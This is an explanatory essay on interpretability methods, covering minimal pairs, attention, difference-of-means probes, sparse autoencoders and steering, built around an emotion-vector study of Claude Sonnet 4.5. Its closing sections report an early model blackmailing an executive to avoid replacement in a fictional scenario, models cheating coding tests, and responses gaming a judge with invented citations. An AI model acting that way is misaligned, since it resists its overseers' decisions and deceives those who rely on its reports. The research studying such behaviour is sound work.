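# Whether a model's different responses to near-identical inputs reveal the concepts it represents

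## How a transformer processes two almost identical inputs

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside the network as it makes these predictions. One of their most common methods is to give the model two inputs that differ in one detail and infer from the difference in its responses which concepts it represents. For example, they might compare "I just took 500 mg of tylenol" with the same sentence with 8000 mg. Tylenol is a brand of paracetamol; 500 mg is an ordinary dose and 8000 mg a dangerous one. A chatbot will normally give routine advice for the ordinary dose and a warning for the dangerous one, but it is unclear whether the model represents danger or only gave more weight to the number.

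Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a slightly longer version of this sentence to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They varied the number in it between safe and dangerous doses and recorded the model's internal state at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. They took the result as evidence that the model responds to what the dose means rather than to surface patterns in the text. Judging that inference requires knowing what can differ between two runs of the same network, and where.

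### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two inputs that are identical except for one controlled change. The term comes from linguistics, and in tests of language models it usually means a grammatical sentence paired with an ungrammatical one. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue that the probability a model assigns to a sentence depends both on how likely anyone is to express that message and on whether the sentence is grammatical. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Comparing those two sentences would wrongly suggest that the model hasn't learned the grammar. Comparing "The moon emerge" with "The moon emerges" keeps the message the same, so the difference in probability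 can be attributed to the error. Hu and colleagues add that a truly minimal pair is an ideal, since two sentences with different words convey at least slightly different messages.

The tylenol pair reverses this arrangement. Both sentences are grammatical, and the researcher deliberately changes the meaning but has to keep the wording fixed. The wording stays nearly the same, though it changes more than it appears to on the page.

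### From tokens to scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens, chunks from a fixed vocabulary that need not be words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes two common ways of splitting numbers. Alibaba's Qwen models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open GPT models have a single token for every number of up to three digits. With one token per digit, 500 takes three tokens and 8000 takes four. With three-digit tokens, 500 takes one and 8000 takes two ("800", then "0"). Either way, the 8000 mg sentence is one token longer, and everything after the number moves one position later. A pair with 1000 mg and 8000 mg would be cleaner,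 because both numbers split the same way and exactly one token differs.

The model next looks up an embedding for each token, which is a long list of numbers. The lookup ignores context, so "took" gets the same embedding in both sentences. Before any layer has run, the two runs therefore differ only at the changed tokens and, if the inputs have different lengths, in the positions of the tokens that follow. That difference already carries some information. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a simple linear classifier could tell from GPT-2's embeddings whether a number was odd or even, with 99.4% agreement on a scale where 0 is chance. It could not tell the remainder after division by three at all.

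From here on each token position keeps a running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer contains an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each of these takes the residual stream as input and adds its result back in. After layer $\ell$, the vector at position $i$ is therefore a sum:

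$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_i^{k} + \mathrm{MLP}_i^{k}\right)$$

Here $x_i^0$ is the embedding and the other terms are what the attention blocks and MLPs have added so far. An MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of units, passes each unit through a nonlinear function, and compresses the result. Only attention moves information from one position to another.

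In a left-to-right model, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The words "I just took" have identical embeddings in both runs, and nothing after them can affect them, so the first layer adds identical updates at those three positions. The second layer then starts from identical vectors there and does the same, and so on through the last layer. All differences between the runs begin at the number and spread to later positions.

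Sofroniew and colleagues took their measurement at a colon, which is the same token in every version of the prompt. Any difference there must have arrived through attention, either directly from the number or through positions in between. "Tylenol" comes after the number, so at the number's position the network has no information about the drug. It can distinguish a dangerous 8000 mg of tylenol from a harmless 8000 mg of water only from the name of the substance onwards. If the model does represent the danger of this dose of this drug, attention must first have carried information about the number forward. The difference at the colon therefore depends on attention whether or not the model has a concept of danger.

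After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, which the model uses to pick the next token.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention block consists of many attention heads that run in parallel. In each head, the query-key (QK) computation determines how much to take from each earlier position, and the output-value (OV) computation determines what to copy from there.

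For the QK part, the head multiplies the vector at the current position $i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the vector at each available position $j$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The attention score measures how well the two match. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, it is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad j \le i$$

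where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range. Softmax then converts the scores for position $i$ into weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to one. The full set of weights is the head's attention pattern.

Since the weights must add up to one, raising the weight on one position lowers the weight on others. Suppose the colon can attend to ten tokens, and the number has a score of 1 while the other nine each have a score of 0. The number gets about 23% of the weight. If its score rises to 3, it gets about 69%, and each of the others drops from 8.5% to 3.4% even though its own score hasn't changed. For this reason, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that explaining why a head attended to one position may require explaining why it did not attend to the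 others.

The OV part supplies the content. The head multiplies the vector at each position by two further matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

A head's QK circuit determines the attention weights $a_{ij}$, and its OV circuit determines what they multiply. The head's output can therefore differ between the two tylenol prompts because the weights changed, the content at the attended positions changed, or both. Elhage and colleagues describe these two functions as completely separable within a head. In their thought experiment, the model is run once to save every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns frozen. Any change that occurs with the patterns frozen cannot come from a change in the attention weights.

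The separation between where a head attends and what it copies is less clean across layers. In the first layer, the colon's query is the same for both doses, at least in a pair of equal length, and only the key at the number differs. By the second layer, the colon's vector may contain something that an earlier head copied from the number. The next query is computed from that vector, so what one head copies can change where a later head attends. Where a head attends is also easier to inspect than what it copies. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) observes that anyone can plot an attention pattern, whereas the copied content is a dense vector, and there is no reason to expect its entries to match anything a person could name.

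### Three kinds of difference

Two runs can differ in their output, in their activations (the vectors inside the network) and in the mechanism that links the two. Kamath and colleagues found all three differences when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, to answer yes or no to whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and then replaced yellow with red. The output changed from "Yes" to "No". The activations also differed, with a signal that the researchers labelled "correct answer" active for yellow and a signal for false statements about equalities active for red. When they traced both signals back, they found that the mechanism differed too, because one set of attention heads carried information from the word "banana" when the colour fitted the fruit and another set did so when it did not.

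Establishing one of these differences does not establish the others. The two replies to the tylenol prompts show that some internal difference affected the output, but not what that difference was. A difference in activations may also have no effect on the reply. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), groups the available methods accordingly: tests of behaviour establish what a model does, readings of its activations locate relevant information, and analysis of mechanisms shows how the computation produces the behaviour.

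### Features, probes and interventions

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes internally. Barez and colleagues define it more strictly, requiring that the internal structure both predict the presence of a concept and be causally relevant to it, so a pattern that merely accompanies the concept would not count. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several different objects that researchers call features and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

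The most common proposal is that a concept may correspond to a direction in the space of the model's activation vectors. A vector with a thousand entries is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction is a line through that space. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), if the activation vector reaches far along the "furriness" direction, the model is representing the input as strongly involving fur.

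A high-level feature represents a meaning rather than a particular word or format. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) asks whether so-called emotion circuits detect emotional meaning or just the word "devastated". In the Tylenol case, a feature for "four-digit number" would be low-level. A high-level feature for danger should also respond to "I just swallowed the whole bottle", which contains no number.

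Researchers read a property from activations with a probe, which is a direction or a small classifier. The odd-or-even test on GPT-2's embeddings was a probe. For their probes, Sofroniew and colleagues found a direction for each of 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" or "calm", and measured how far the model's activations extended along it.

Logit difference measures a model's output as the score, or logit, for one answer token minus the logit for another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) gives the example of the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Because softmax exponentiates the logits, this difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a difference of 2 means "Paris" is about 7.4 times as probable as "Rome".

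Activation patching copies an internal state from the run on one input into the run on another and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, runs the Colosseum prompt with one of them pasted in, and checks how far the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", then repeats this for other parts of the network. Patching detects only what differs between the prompts. If one prompt names Angela Merkel and the other Joe Biden, it will find parts that distinguish the two leaders but miss any part that responds to both as political leaders. With the tylenol prompts, one could paste the state at the colon from the 8000 mg run into the 500 mg run and see whether the reply becomes a warning.

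In steering, researchers add a single direction to the model's activations, at a strength they choose, and observe how its output changes. Sofroniew and colleagues added a "blissful" direction while the model processed the description of an activity, and the model then chose that activity more often. Patching instead inserts an entire state taken from a real run.

### The two accounts

On the feature account, a consistent difference across minimal pairs shows that the network represents the concept the researcher varied. The two Tylenol prompts would produce activations at different points along a direction that represents danger, and this difference would cause the different replies.

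A change in attention can also explain the difference. Heads at the colon would give more weight to 8000 than to 500 and so copy more information from the number's position, without the model needing to represent danger.

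## The case for reading concepts off paired differences

The feature account rests on an ordinary rule of experimental design. If two inputs differ in one property and a model responds to them differently, the model is sensitive either to that property or to something that changed along with it. One pair can't distinguish the two. Across many pairs that differ in the same property but have little else in common, the accidental differences should vary while the effect of the property recurs. The simplest explanation of a consistent difference in the model's responses is then that the network encodes the property. Most of the researchers whose methods follow add controls, and none defends the strict view that a consistent difference is proof by itself. Much of the case depends on how good the controls are.

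### Why subtraction works for grammar

Linguists were the first to use this reasoning systematically on language models. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, traces it to Marvin and Linzen, who in 2018 tested models on phenomena such as subject-verb agreement. In 2020 Warstadt and colleagues scaled it up in BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which has 67,000 sentence pairs in 67 datasets. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

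Hu and colleagues turn their distinction between message and grammar into a formula. A grammatical sentence $s$ is about as probable as its message $m$, and its ungrammatical partner $s'$ pays a penalty for the error:

$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m), \qquad \log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \epsilon + \log A$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the small probability that a writer makes an error. $A$ accounts for the number of possible errors and the probability of neighbouring messages, and the theory treats it as constant. Subtracting one expression from the other removes $\log P(m)$, so the difference depends on the error and not on how often people write about moons.

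The theory predicts that a model's grammatical knowledge will be visible in matched pairs but not when the same sentences are pooled. On standard English pairs, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. Hu and colleagues then pooled the sentences and tried to separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones by their scores. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscores a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC never exceeded 0.75, even with corrections for length and word frequency. The two figures are roughly comparable, so pairing gains only about five points over the best correction. They also found that the more closely two sentences in a pair matched in meaning, the more strongly their probabilities were correlated. This is better support for the theory, because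 the probabilities should be correlated if a shared message drives both.

Leivada and colleagues object that people can judge a sentence without seeing a matched alternative, so a model that needs one already differs from people. Hu and colleagues reply that models learn the probabilities of strings in training, and these depend on both message and grammar, so a fair test has to separate the two.

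When interpretability researchers apply the same reasoning to concepts, they often subtract activations instead of log-probabilities. The derivation above does not cover activations, so researchers have to check in each study the assumption that everything irrelevant cancels.

### Comparing outputs, in two steps or in many

The simplest version of this method needs only the model's outputs. Katz extends it from pairs to rating scales. The prompt stops just before a rating from 1 to 5, and the researcher records the surprisal (negative log probability) of each number. The lowest point on the resulting curve is the model's most probable rating, and a flat curve indicates uncertainty. In tasks such as detecting figurative language, the lowest points were generally near the expected ratings.

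The input can change by degrees too. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, used an image-editing model to darken an animal's fur in small steps and recorded a classifier's output at each step. Their score is the average size of the change:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathfrak{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathfrak{X}} \left|\nabla_x F(I_x)\right|$$

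where $I_x$ is the image with the property at level $x$, $F$ is the classifier's output and $\mathfrak{X}$ is the set of levels. A score of 0.01 means that the output moves by one percentage point per step on average. Taking absolute values matters because an effect can reverse. Suppose someone's hair goes from brown through grey to white, and the probability of the label "old" runs 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2. Comparing the first image with the last would show no effect, although every step changed the output by 0.2. To rule out noise, Penzel and Denzler shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and check whether the true order gives an unusual score.

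A test of the method compared classifiers trained with and without a known colour bias. One was trained to tell cats from dogs on ordinary photographs, a second on only dark cats and light dogs, and a third on the reverse. The second classifier was 94% accurate on new images of dark cats and light dogs, and 46% accurate when the colours were swapped. In a test image of a dog, changing the fur colour flipped the decisions of both biased classifiers but not that of the ordinary one. Darkening the background flipped none of the decisions.

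The scores are less decisive. Fur colour scored about 0.011 for the biased classifiers and 0.0099 for the ordinary one, and even the tiny background effects (0.0006 or less) were statistically significant. A reliable response to a property therefore doesn't show that the classifier bases its decision on it. The scores differed more clearly between skin-lesion classifiers. Some archive photographs of harmless moles contain coloured patches, and Penzel and Denzler pasted such patches into images of melanoma, a skin cancer. A network trained on moles with patches scored 0.0053, and the same architecture trained without patches scored 0.0006. The first network also began to classify the melanomas as harmless.

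The researcher must name the property in advance and trust the edit to change nothing else. A person can check the edit by looking at the pictures, but nobody can inspect an activation vector that way.

### Difference of means, worked by hand

To look for a property inside the network, researchers most often compute a difference of means. They collect $P$ pairs, record the activation $a$ at the same layer and position for both members of each pair, and average the differences:

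$$d = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\left(a(s_i^{+}) - a(s_i^{-})\right)$$

The plus sign marks the side where the concept is present. The result equals the average of one side minus the average of the other.

An invented example with two-dimensional activations shows the arithmetic. The concept is danger, and the three pairs are about different things.

| Pair (dangerous or safe) | Dangerous | Safe | Difference |
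|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol: 8000 mg or 1000 mg | (8, 3) | (1, 2) | (7, 1) |
| Ice on a lake: 2 cm or 40 cm thick | (3, 8) | (4, 1) | (−1, 7) |
| Kitchen smells of gas or of bread | (4, 4) | (1, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Average | (5, 5) | (2, 1) | (3, 4) |

The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8). An activation's score is its projection onto this direction, which is 0.6 times its first entry plus 0.8 times its second. The dangerous sentences score 7 on average and the safe ones score 2, so the midpoint, 4.5, is a natural dividing line. All six sentences fall on the correct side of it. A new sentence, "I just swallowed the whole bottle", has activation (6, 3), so its score is 3.6 + 2.4 = 6.0, on the dangerous side.

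Averaging removes the influence of number size in this example because the larger number is the dangerous one with Tylenol and the smaller number is the dangerous one with ice. A direction built from the Tylenol pair alone would be (7, 1), rescaled to length one. Thin ice and thick ice would then both score 4.1, so their scores would not show which was dangerous. If every dangerous sentence had contained the larger number, averaging would not have removed the influence of number size.

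### Comparing which features switch on

A difference of means gives one direction for one concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks each activation into many parts before anyone makes a comparison. It is a small network that learns to reconstruct activation vectors through a hidden layer with far more units than the vector has entries, under a constraint that keeps most units at zero. For an activation $x$, the hidden units take the values

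$$F(x) = \tau\left(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\right)$$

where $\tau$ sets weak values to zero, and the autoencoder rebuilds $x$ as $W_d F(x) + b_d$. Each unit, or latent, has its own column in $W_d$, so each contributes its own direction to the reconstruction. *Position* (2025), which recommends these autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. If the latents met that standard, a researcher could run both members of a pair and list the concepts that had switched on or off.

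Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether the lists behave that way. They started with sentences such as "This is a shovel" and added adjectives one at a time, up to five, in 200 such sequences. A yellow shovel is still a shovel. The latents active on the noun should therefore stay active while the adjective adds some of its own. They measured the share that disappeared:

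$$R = \frac{\left|\text{active for the plain noun, inactive with adjectives}\right|}{\left|\text{active for the plain noun}\right|}$$

If eight latents are active for "shovel" and two of them are off for "yellow shovel", 25% of the original latents have turned off, so $R$ is 25%. In artificial data with known features, sufficiently wide autoencoders could keep all the original latents active and add new ones. On real language-model activations, Bolik and colleagues found a substantial mismatch between how much the latents changed and how much people would say the concept had changed.

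This makes it harder to infer that a concept has changed because a latent has switched on or off. A latent that is active for "shovel" but not for "yellow shovel" can hardly represent being a shovel, even if its other examples suggest that label. The autoencoder may be at fault, or the model may represent a yellow shovel as something other than a shovel plus yellow. Some autoencoders also fix the number of active latents, so when one switches on, another must switch off. A researcher comparing the latents active for each input would then see some disappear even if the model still represented the original concept.

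### How soon the model responds

Subtracting two averages always produces some direction, even if the network doesn't use it. One way to check is to push an activation along the direction and see whether later layers respond more readily than to other pushes of the same size.

The test relies on activation plateaus. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim rotated activations from real text in random directions. GPT-2's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Artificial activations drawn at random had no such plateau around them.

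A possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than their vectors have dimensions. The concept directions must then overlap, so activity along one leaks slightly into many others, and the network would need to filter out these small leaks. A random push should look like leakage because it spreads thinly over many concepts, whereas a push along a true concept direction should take effect at a smaller size. Heimersheim initially reported such an effect, using differences between unrelated activations as rough stand-ins for concept directions. He lost confidence in it after later work found that the choice of random baseline might explain much of the gap between these directions and random ones.

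The follow-up uses proper pairs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, computed differences of means from at least 30 pairs per concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" for gender. Other concepts included wealth, sentiment, verb tense, natural languages and programming languages. They took activations from 30 unrelated five-token texts and rotated each towards a concept direction, keeping its length constant:

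$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\lVert a\rVert\,\hat{d}_{\perp}$$

where $\hat{d}_{\perp}$ is the part of the concept direction at right angles to $a$, scaled to length one. They made the change at an early layer and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. The angle at which this movement crosses a threshold marks the edge of the plateau.

In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the wealth and gender directions produced a larger response than random directions for at least 63% of the texts at every angle. The random directions are a fairly weak baseline, because they were spread evenly over the whole space, and Heimersheim's earlier experiments had found that GPT-2 responds unusually weakly to such directions.

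A mixture of two concept directions makes a harder test. If the model responds only to the overall size of a push, mixing the directions makes no difference. If it responds to each concept separately, a mixture is only partly aligned with either and has to go further before the plateau ends. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the edge of the plateau with the curve

$$x^p + y^p = 1$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the amounts of push along the two directions, each as a fraction of what that direction needs on its own. An exponent of 2 means that only the overall size counts, and a larger exponent means that the individual directions are special. Directions from concept pairs gave about 2.3, and the result held in six models from different developers, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Mistral-7B. Random directions gave about 2, as did the directions along which activations vary most. Sparse-autoencoder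 directions came out above 2 but lower than those from pairs.

The effect is consistent but small. With an exponent of 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction alone. Random directions do not show the effect, though, and it is hard to explain if a difference of means is merely a by-product of subtraction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call their directions "candidate" features and add that interpretable steering would not settle whether the directions are features either.

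Models also report on concept directions more accurately than on random ones. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether models could locate a vector inserted at one of ten positions. With random vectors matched in size to the concept vectors, accuracy was 0.8% for a Qwen model, 6.7% for a Llama model and zero for a Gemma model, over 180,000 trials each. All three did far better with concept vectors, so the size of the disturbance alone cannot explain their reports.

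### Pairs that never name the concept

A direction can affect a network's behavior without representing the concept researchers had in mind. If all the sentences describing danger in a set contain the word "danger", the difference of means may encode only that word. Researchers can reduce this risk by writing pairs that convey the concept without naming it.

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, did this for four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and a general category for doubt. They wrote twelve pairs for each kind, all without words for uncertainty. In one pair, a tag gives a kitten's weight as 9 kilograms in one version and 4 in the other, and the question is how much the kitten weighs. Nine kilograms is implausible for a kitten, though this is never stated. In another pair, a morning van and an evening van hold different numbers of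 crates. One version has "it" loaded to three quarters of capacity, and the other replaces "it" with "the morning van".

Braun and colleagues computed a difference of means for each kind in Qwen3.5-27B and translated these directions into words with the J-lens. The J-lens averages a direction's effect on the final layer over many texts to estimate which words the direction makes more likely. For the kitten set, "dubious" ranked first out of 248,320 vocabulary items, "suspicious" second and "questionable" fifth. For the van set, "ambiguous" ranked second and "ambiguity" fifth. The direction for missing information mostly produced words for being unable, many of them Chinese, although the prompts were in English. The best matches were 1.5 to 2 times as close as those for random directions, which returned fragments of code and mixed scripts.

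The kitten set is the most convincing of the four, because Braun and colleagues measured it at the last token of the prompt. They measured the other three at the marker that ends the model's reasoning, by which point the model may already have written "ambiguous". Those three directions also overlap heavily, with cosine similarities between 0.51 and 0.65, where 1 would mean the same direction. The evidence is therefore stronger for a general sense that something is wrong with the question than for cleanly separate kinds of uncertainty.

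### Why unseen wording carries the argument

Separating the original pairs proves very little, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, some direction will split almost any sixty sentences into almost any two groups of thirty. A prediction of the feature account that is less likely to hold by chance is that a direction found with one set of wordings should also separate sentences that express the same concept in different words. A direction that encoded the original words should fail to separate these new sentences.

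*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports such a test for correctness. Researchers trained a probe on Qwen2-7B's activations for right and wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions. The probe's AUC was 0.998 on the original answers and 0.926 on reworded answers to questions it had not seen. The AUC stayed high, but the rewording was mild. Templates added openings such as "To be precise" or "Simply put" and left the answer intact. The result rules out dependence on a fixed opening, but it is much weaker evidence about answers that express the same fact in different words.

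Braun and colleagues set a harder test with 100 pairs of responses to the same tasks. One response in each pair did the task, and the other gamed the stated scoring rule, for instance by telling the judge that it deserved a high score. The cheating took 33 forms, from stuffing in keywords to inventing citations. They computed the difference of means, decoded it into words and built a new direction from those words. Then they left out one form of cheating at a time, rebuilt the direction from the rest and tested it on the omitted form. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.97 in three models, compared with about 0.6 for response length alone.

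The direction generalised to unseen wording, but it did not represent cheating. The words decoded from it included "joke" and "fake" in the French company Mistral's Magistral model, and "ironically" and "bizarre" in Google's Gemma 4. It worked best on responses that read as absurd and worst on plausible invented citations and excessive politeness. Braun and colleagues conclude that it tracks absurdity and pretence, which happen to accompany most of the cheating in the set. The generalisation was good evidence of a high-level feature, but the cases where it failed showed that the feature was not the one the pairs were labelled with.

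### What one added vector leaves out

Even a correctly named direction only partly describes what changed. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) measured how much of the change in a model's activations a single vector can capture when the prompt's instruction changes. They gave models the same stories under two questions, such as what topic a text is about and what emotion it expresses. They then looked for a single mathematical rule to convert the activations under the first question into those under the second. The simplest rule adds the same vector to every activation, and the best such vector is the difference of means. More complex rules also rotate the activations, stretch them, or mix their dimensions freely. To test each rule, they applied it at one layer while the model processed new inputs under the first question, then checked whether the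 model behaved as if it had received the second.

Across three language models, three vision-language models and six datasets, the added vector explained the largest share of the change and substantially shifted the answers. It could not reproduce how the model arranged the inputs relative to one another, because adding the same vector to every point leaves the distances between them unchanged. Stories that the model had grouped by topic stayed that way, although the second question required grouping them by emotion. Only rules that mixed dimensions came close to recovering the new arrangement, and they also brought the answers closer to those under the second question.

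A single vector may work better for minimal pairs, because replacing a whole instruction is a much larger change than replacing a dose. But the same problem can arise on a smaller scale. In the invented example, adding the danger direction (3, 4) to the safe kitchen sentence gives exactly the dangerous one. Adding it to the safe Tylenol sentence gives (4, 6), but the dangerous Tylenol sentence is at (8, 3).

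## Emotion vectors and the medicine-dose test

The Tylenol prompts come from a study by Sofroniew and colleagues, who built directions for emotions from short stories on 100 everyday topics, none of which involves a dose of medicine. They measured how the model's activation along those directions changed when only the dose in a user's message changed. Because the prompts were separate from the stories, the test is harder to pass by accident than one that reuses the sentences a direction was built from.

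### From stories to vectors

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories itself. For each of 171 emotion words, it wrote twelve one-paragraph stories on each of the 100 topics, 205,200 in all, about a character who feels that emotion. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms. Every emotion had the same topics. A tenant receives an eviction notice in stories for both "happy" and "desperate", for example, so the topic alone doesn't indicate the emotion.

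Sofroniew and colleagues ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream over every token of each story from the 50th onwards. The opening words often give little sign of a character's mood, so including them would dilute the average. They then averaged over all the stories for one emotion $e$ to get $\bar a_e$, and subtracted the mean over all the emotions:

$$v_e = \bar a_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar a_{e'}$$

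This version of the difference of means compares each emotion with the whole set, whereas a version built from pairs compares a concept with its opposite or its absence. The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common, such as being narrative prose, and keeps what distinguishes a frightened character from the average one.

Unrelated properties of a text could still move the activations along these vectors. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model on dialogues without emotional content and computed the principal components of its activations, which are the directions along which they vary most. They took enough components $u_1, \dots, u_K$ to account for half the variance and removed them from every emotion vector:

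$$\hat v_e = v_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K}(v_e \cdot u_k)\,u_k$$

If an emotion vector were (3, 4) and the neutral dialogues varied mainly along the first axis, removing that axis would leave (0, 4). The assumption is that whatever varies among texts without emotion is not emotion. This step mostly reduced fluctuations from one token to the next, and the main findings also held without it.

The resulting vectors passed some basic checks. When multiplied by the unembedding matrix, the "desperate" vector raised the scores of "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". The vectors also responded to messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog has died. Most of these measurements, including the dose test, come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

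### Changing only the dose

As the Tylenol dose increased from safe to life-threatening, activation at the colon before the reply rose along the "afraid" vector and fell along the "calm" vector. The two results are not fully independent, because vectors for opposed emotions tend to point in opposite directions and a rise along one usually brings a fall along the other.

*Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (Hong, 2026), an independent reproduction of the study on an open model, reports that the cosine similarities in the published plots range from about −0.08 to 0.08. These values are small, but they are about as large as those for messages with obvious emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude from this evidence that the vectors track meaning.

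Their test used six templates in which only a number changes. Hong describes two of them, the Tylenol dose and the number of hours a person has gone without food or drink. In both, a larger number means a worse situation, so neither can distinguish a response to danger from a response to large numbers. A template in which a larger number means less danger, such as the thickness of ice on a lake, could distinguish them.

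A further experiment compared two doses with the same number of digits. The user reports feeling great after taking either 1000 or 8000 mg of Tylenol, says all the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. Only the first digit of the dose differs. At that digit, the early layers showed no clear difference along the emotion vectors. In later layers, the 8000 mg message scored increasingly higher along "terrified", and the difference was pronounced at the colon. The cheerful wording is identical in both messages, so it can't explain this difference.

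Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the late growth as the model combining the dose with its context. That is plausible, but the same growth at the colon would also appear if a head in a later layer just copied more information from the number. The layer at which the difference appears therefore doesn't show what information reached the colon.

A high "afraid" reading at the colon may also reflect the alarmed tone of the coming reply more than the danger itself. In eight other prompts, Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vector values at the colon correlated with those in the model's reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for values at the end of the user's message. Some part of the network must still have distinguished the two doses for the replies to differ, but the vector at the colon could be a result of that computation.

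### Steering preferences and behaviour

To test whether the vectors affect the output, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. The model chose between the activities in every pair, presented in both orders, and its 4,032 choices were converted into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

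They then split the activities into two groups of 32 and added one emotion vector at a time while the model processed the descriptions in one group. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points would raise an activity's chance of beating an evenly matched one from 50% to about 77%, and a loss of 303 would lower it to about 15%. Across 35 emotion vectors, each vector's earlier correlation with preference predicted its steering effect (r = 0.85).

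That agreement is hard to explain if the vectors accompany preferences without influencing them. However, each added vector had half the average length of the residual stream, and steering this strong could make the model's descriptions of an activity no longer match it. Under "blissful" steering, the model described defrauding elderly people as making someone's day brighter. Some of the change in preference may therefore come from the model misreading the option.

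Much smaller pushes also had large effects. In one fictional office scenario, an early version of the model could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive, and it did so in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a tenth of the strength used in the preference test raised the blackmail rate to 72%, while adding the "calm" vector instead, at the same strength, lowered it to zero.

The vectors may affect behaviour without representing emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the model represents features of a situation, such as how constrained its options are and whether consequences are reversible. Emotion vectors would pick up these features because people describe such situations in emotional language. Peiris cites coding tasks in which the model could pass the tests only by cheating. Sofroniew and colleagues found that cheating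 rose from about 5% to 70% as they moved from subtracting the "desperate" vector to adding it, yet an example with the vector added showed no visible desperation. Subtracting "calm" also increased cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters. Peiris argues that if desperation caused the cheating, adding more of it should have made the text look desperate.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because people can also act out of desperation while writing calmly. Peiris proposes tests to distinguish the two readings but does not run them. On either reading, the vector in the dose test would track a high-level feature. The concept "someone has done something dangerous that may be hard to undo" is as far removed from the digits in the prompt as fear is, and the stories could easily produce a vector that mixes the two.

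### Recalling an emotion from earlier in the text

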